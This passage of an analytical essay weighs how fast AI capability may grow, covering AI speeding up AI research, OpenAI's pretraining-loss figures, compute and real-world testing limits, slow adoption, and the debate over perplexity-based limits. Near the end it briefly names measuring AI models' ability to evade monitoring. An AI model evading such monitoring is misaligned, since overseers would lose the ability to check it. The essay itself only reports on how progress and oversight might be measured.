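AI is most like machining in its intermediate payoff, but the income from any one advance doesn't last. The price of reaching a given score falls fastest when the score is new, by about 66% a quarter, or 75-fold in a year, according to 爱范儿. A company that wants to keep charging high prices must therefore keep improving its models. But training the best models takes more and more capital, according to the same article. If the cost of the next model outgrew the income from the last one, AI would start to look more like fusion.

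The case for a low d rests on how developers divide the work. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes three layers. Pretraining gives a model knowledge by having it predict huge amounts of text, later training teaches it to use that knowledge, and surrounding software called a harness lets it apply the knowledge to a task. A team can improve a harness without retraining the model. Inside the model, nearly every part affects every other, but training adjusts them all automatically, so engineers don't have to rework them by hand. The fastest domains in the patent survey were also largely in software, although the figures for those domains were the survey's least reliable.

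Proof that a goal is possible looks like a poor predictor of how fast a field advances. Human brains show that a physical object can have human intelligence, which is better evidence that human-level AI is possible than ribosomes are for diamond-building machines. But physicists knew that the Sun runs on fusion before anyone tried to build a reactor, and reactors were still slow to build. Having a usable measure of progress does not separate the fast cases from the slow ones either, since fusion had an excellent one.

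The other rows favour AI, but three cases, all with known outcomes, cannot show which features matter most. Machining also had strong payoffs and self-improving tools, yet its accuracy improved by only about 5% a year. If AI keeps improving much faster than that, the reason is probably quicker trials, faster-growing inputs, or a stronger form of self-improvement.

### Tools that improve the tools

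A more accurate lathe can cut parts for a still more accurate lathe, but progress in machining sped up only slowly because it also depended on the thinking of a limited number of people like Maudslay and Whitworth. They also needed customers who would pay for the extra accuracy.

AI writes code, runs experiments and proposes changes to the next model, so an improvement in AI adds to the labour available for further improvements. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, as measured by AECI, the company's internal capabilities index, which is modelled on a public index from Epoch AI.

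Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger boost to researchers:

1. Progress comes from bigger training runs and from better methods. Suppose each used to supply half of it. If training runs keep growing at their old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
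2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace of discovery grows as the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.
3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the boost must keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a roughly twelvefold boost, but people can easily misjudge their own speed. METR's *Notes* include a more cautious calculation from July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI, and METR's Thomas Kwa inferred from this that coding agents alone had made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

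The third step of Cotra's argument agrees with the interaction model of technological progress, in which a sudden tenfold increase in attempts speeds a field up only for a while. For the speedup to last, effort has to grow faster. In AI, that extra growth would have to come from the loop.

Whether AI progress speeds up or slows down can depend on how much faster research goes when AI adds labour. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the first step in capability takes a year and each later step needs twice as much research as the one before. If each step also makes AI useful enough to triple the research labour, and the pace of research is proportional to labour, the steps take 12, 8 and 5.3 months, and keep getting shorter. If experiments are a bottleneck, so that the pace grows only as the square root of labour, tripling the labour speeds up research by a factor of 1.7, and the steps take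 12, 14 and 16 months.

Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) finds strong new evidence that better models supply more research labour, but little about how far computing power limits progress. Anthropic's pace doubled without faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models), which counts against the view that extra labour is almost useless without such growth. But a shortage of computing power could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. Some new methods may also work only in very large models, which would make software progress depend on the supply of chips. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation of compounding progress gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year. Davidson thinks progress may or may not compound in this way, and the thin evidence on the computing bottleneck justifies his caution.

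Some critics doubt that AI caused most of the doubling. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, says METR credited AI with 80% of the speed-up. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute is the computing power used for research. He calculates that AI's own share falls below half if Anthropic added compute in proportion to the help it got from AI. The gain from the extra compute still depends partly on AI, because the company would have had less reason to buy it otherwise. But a speed-up that relies on extra compute would be harder to sustain if chips became scarce.

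The blogger nostalgebraist offers a more damaging explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI doing research, because AI agents were then too weak to help much. Anthropic may only have got the same one-off gain later. METR thinks that other factors contributed in late 2025, but that AI accounts for most of the remaining speed-up. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations.

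### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The data below come from a different company, OpenAI, and use a different measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models, also called log-perplexity. Raschka explains that this is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next in a text, then averaging the results. A perfect predictor would score zero. Reversing the logarithm turns a loss back into a typical probability, as in the last column below. The losses come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

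| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the size of a training run, would have suggested a slowdown.

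AI's help with research could explain such a jump, but so could OpenAI catching up after a delay. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company fixed its problems, it could apply the delayed improvements and use the computing power it had acquired in the meantime. The longer record fits this explanation fairly well. From GPT-3.5 in 2022 to the autumn of 2026, the loss fell by 0.23, or roughly 0.06 a year. The recent rate is about two and a half times that average, so the sevenfold figure is high partly because the earlier period was slow.

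If OpenAI was catching up, the fall should slow in 2027 once it has used the delayed research. If AI researchers caused the jump, the fall should continue or steepen that year. The data cannot yet show which explanation is right, and the measurements may be less reliable than they look. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the test text is a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it.

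AI's loop already looks stronger than the one in machining, where a new tool contributed no research. But neither company's record shows that the loop can sustain itself.

### Reasons capability might slow

The most measurable reason is slower growth in the supply of computing power. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026). The time it takes to grow tenfold has therefore lengthened from 1.3 years to 2.5. If AI research is limited mainly by experiments, slower growth in computing power would weaken the whole feedback loop.

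Cheaper computing explains only a small part of recent AI progress. Roodman and Bye estimate that the price of reaching a given AI score falls six times as fast as the price of computing. If chips kept getting cheaper at their usual rate, they would account for about a sixth of that fall in logarithmic terms, and most of the rest would have to come from better software. Software can keep improving while chip sales grow more slowly, though its developers also need chips to test their ideas.

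Physical tasks set a different limit, because nobody can speed up tests in the real world. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a discussion of *AI as Normal Technology* by the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares two AI projects. AlphaZero learned to beat every human chess player by playing against itself for three hours. The robotaxi company Waymo took about twenty years to develop its cars, roughly 60,000 times as long, because it had to test each version on real roads. As recently as November 2026, Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the US after some of its cars drove into a construction closure. Drug trials have the same limit. An AI might design a cancer drug in a day, but doctors would still have to wait years to learn whether patients lived longer.

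This argument covers only goals that need slow physical tests. Much of the work of improving AI systems happens on computers, so AI research could advance quickly while progress on self-driving cars and drug trials stayed slow. Simulation may also replace some of the tests, as it does in chess, but only where people understand the real process well enough to simulate it.

The gap between checkable and open-ended tasks may matter more. A computer can check whether a proof is correct or a program passes its tests, and a company can use the result to train its next model. It is much harder to check automatically whether a business plan is wise. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on the two kinds of task. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research but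 do not assume this would lead to superintelligence.

In March 2026, METR found that roughly half of the code changes by recent AI agents that passed a popular benchmark's automatic tests were not good enough for the projects' maintainers to accept. This is a clear gap between passing automatic tests and producing acceptable work, but AI has been improving quickly at both. On the Remote Labor Index, where people judge AI's results against professional work, the best score has risen from 2.5% to 41.3%. The index uses freelance projects, however, which are easier to check than running a company because they come with a written brief and a definite product.

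Some predicted limits on AI have held up badly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AFP reported that by September 2026 AI systems had taken the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest. But in a separate comparison, a team of ten professionals tied with the ten best bots, so the forecasting prediction has not clearly failed. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. This comes close to contradicting the persuasion prediction, although giving to charity need not be against the donor's interests.

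### How slowly people adopt new technologies

Jason Crawford argued in a 2024 essay for Roots of Progress that big transitions take decades even when the outcome looks obvious. Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712. Factories took more than fifty years to use engines widely, steamships and locomotives took about a century, and farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. At first the railways increased the number of horses, because horses carried goods between the station and the customer.

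Much of that delay was due to limited capability. Newcomen's engine wasted fuel, produced only back-and-forth motion, and was as big as a shed. Steam engines never became light enough for most farms, which could not use tractors until there were petrol engines. Crawford identified the same kind of weaknesses in AI in 2024: poor memory, little ability to plan, and unreliable answers. AI has since improved a great deal in these areas, so this part of the comparison is weaker than when he wrote it.

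Electric motors are a better example of slow adoption. They worked well by the late nineteenth century but did not transform factories for about another fifty years. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long shaft, with the machines lined up along it. Replacing the engine with one large motor brought little benefit. The benefit came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building to suit the flow of work. In the interaction model's terms, d was high for the factory even though the motor was simple to install.

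Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path of a technology into invention, product development, adoption by users, and wider changes in organisations and laws. They cite a survey from August 2024, now old, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. More importantly, they argue that each stage supplies lessons for the earlier ones, so slow adoption also slows improvements in capability. This argument fits driverless cars well but fits coding and mathematics poorly, because AI companies can generate problems and check the answers themselves in those fields.

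One reply to Crawford is that AI can replace a worker without a redesign of the workplace. Unlike a motor, an AI system can take instructions by email, use the same software as the worker it replaces, and return the same kind of file. A magazine that sends its briefs to an illustrator can send the next one to an image generator the same evening. AI can also do some of its own installation work, such as connecting old databases and rewriting procedures, which people had to do for every earlier technology.

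The reply works best where a business already buys finished work from outsiders, and less well where a job depends on unwritten habits, personal trust or legal responsibility. This may be why the AI managers that Wiblin described still struggled. The reply also depends on reliability, because a firm that gets an acceptable result from 41% of its projects must pay somebody to find the other 59%, which adds a new job to the workplace.

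People who agree that the AI transition will take decades may still disagree about when it began. A twenty-year transition, which would be quick compared with the spread of steam power, would end around 2032 if it started with the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012, and around 2042 if it started with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

### The dispute over perplexity

American AI companies now disagree about which measure of progress to watch. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most of a model's intelligence comes from one simple process, training it to predict text, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, would therefore track progress more directly than a changing collection of tests. Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits based partly on loss, and to cross each limit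 only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

The closest thing to a published estimate of how far AI has to go is a target loss of 0.68 to 0.70. The midpoint of that range is 0.07 below a loss of 0.76. Loss would fall that far in about five months at the pace since February 2026, or in about three years at the earlier pace. But the result is described only as "further transformative capabilities", and Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The loss also can't reach zero, because no predictor could foresee every choice a writer makes, and nobody knows how low it can go.

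Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks to using loss as a limit, which oaoage's Japanese summary, *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists with examples.

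Loss doesn't capture what models gain from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the three, 0.876, but scored only 137. Companies can also change their loss figure by adjusting their training or the format of the test. A limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies held at a limit could use the time to find better training methods.

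In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue if loss were capped. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast as the best models' overall capability, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies under a cap would put more effort into improving capability in other ways. The estimate supports Kaplan's objection that loss is an incomplete measure of progress, but loss still captures about half of it and is useful alongside other measures.

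Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Each tests its models on its own code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes of the loss curves. A shared set of secret test texts would help, but models would still divide text into tokens differently.

Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* similarly proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. For predicting pace, AI's share of the research and the division of computing power are most useful together. If AI did a growing share of the research while computing power for experiments grew no faster than before, a steady pace would suggest that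 experiments were the bottleneck, and a rising pace would suggest that the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research was strengthening.
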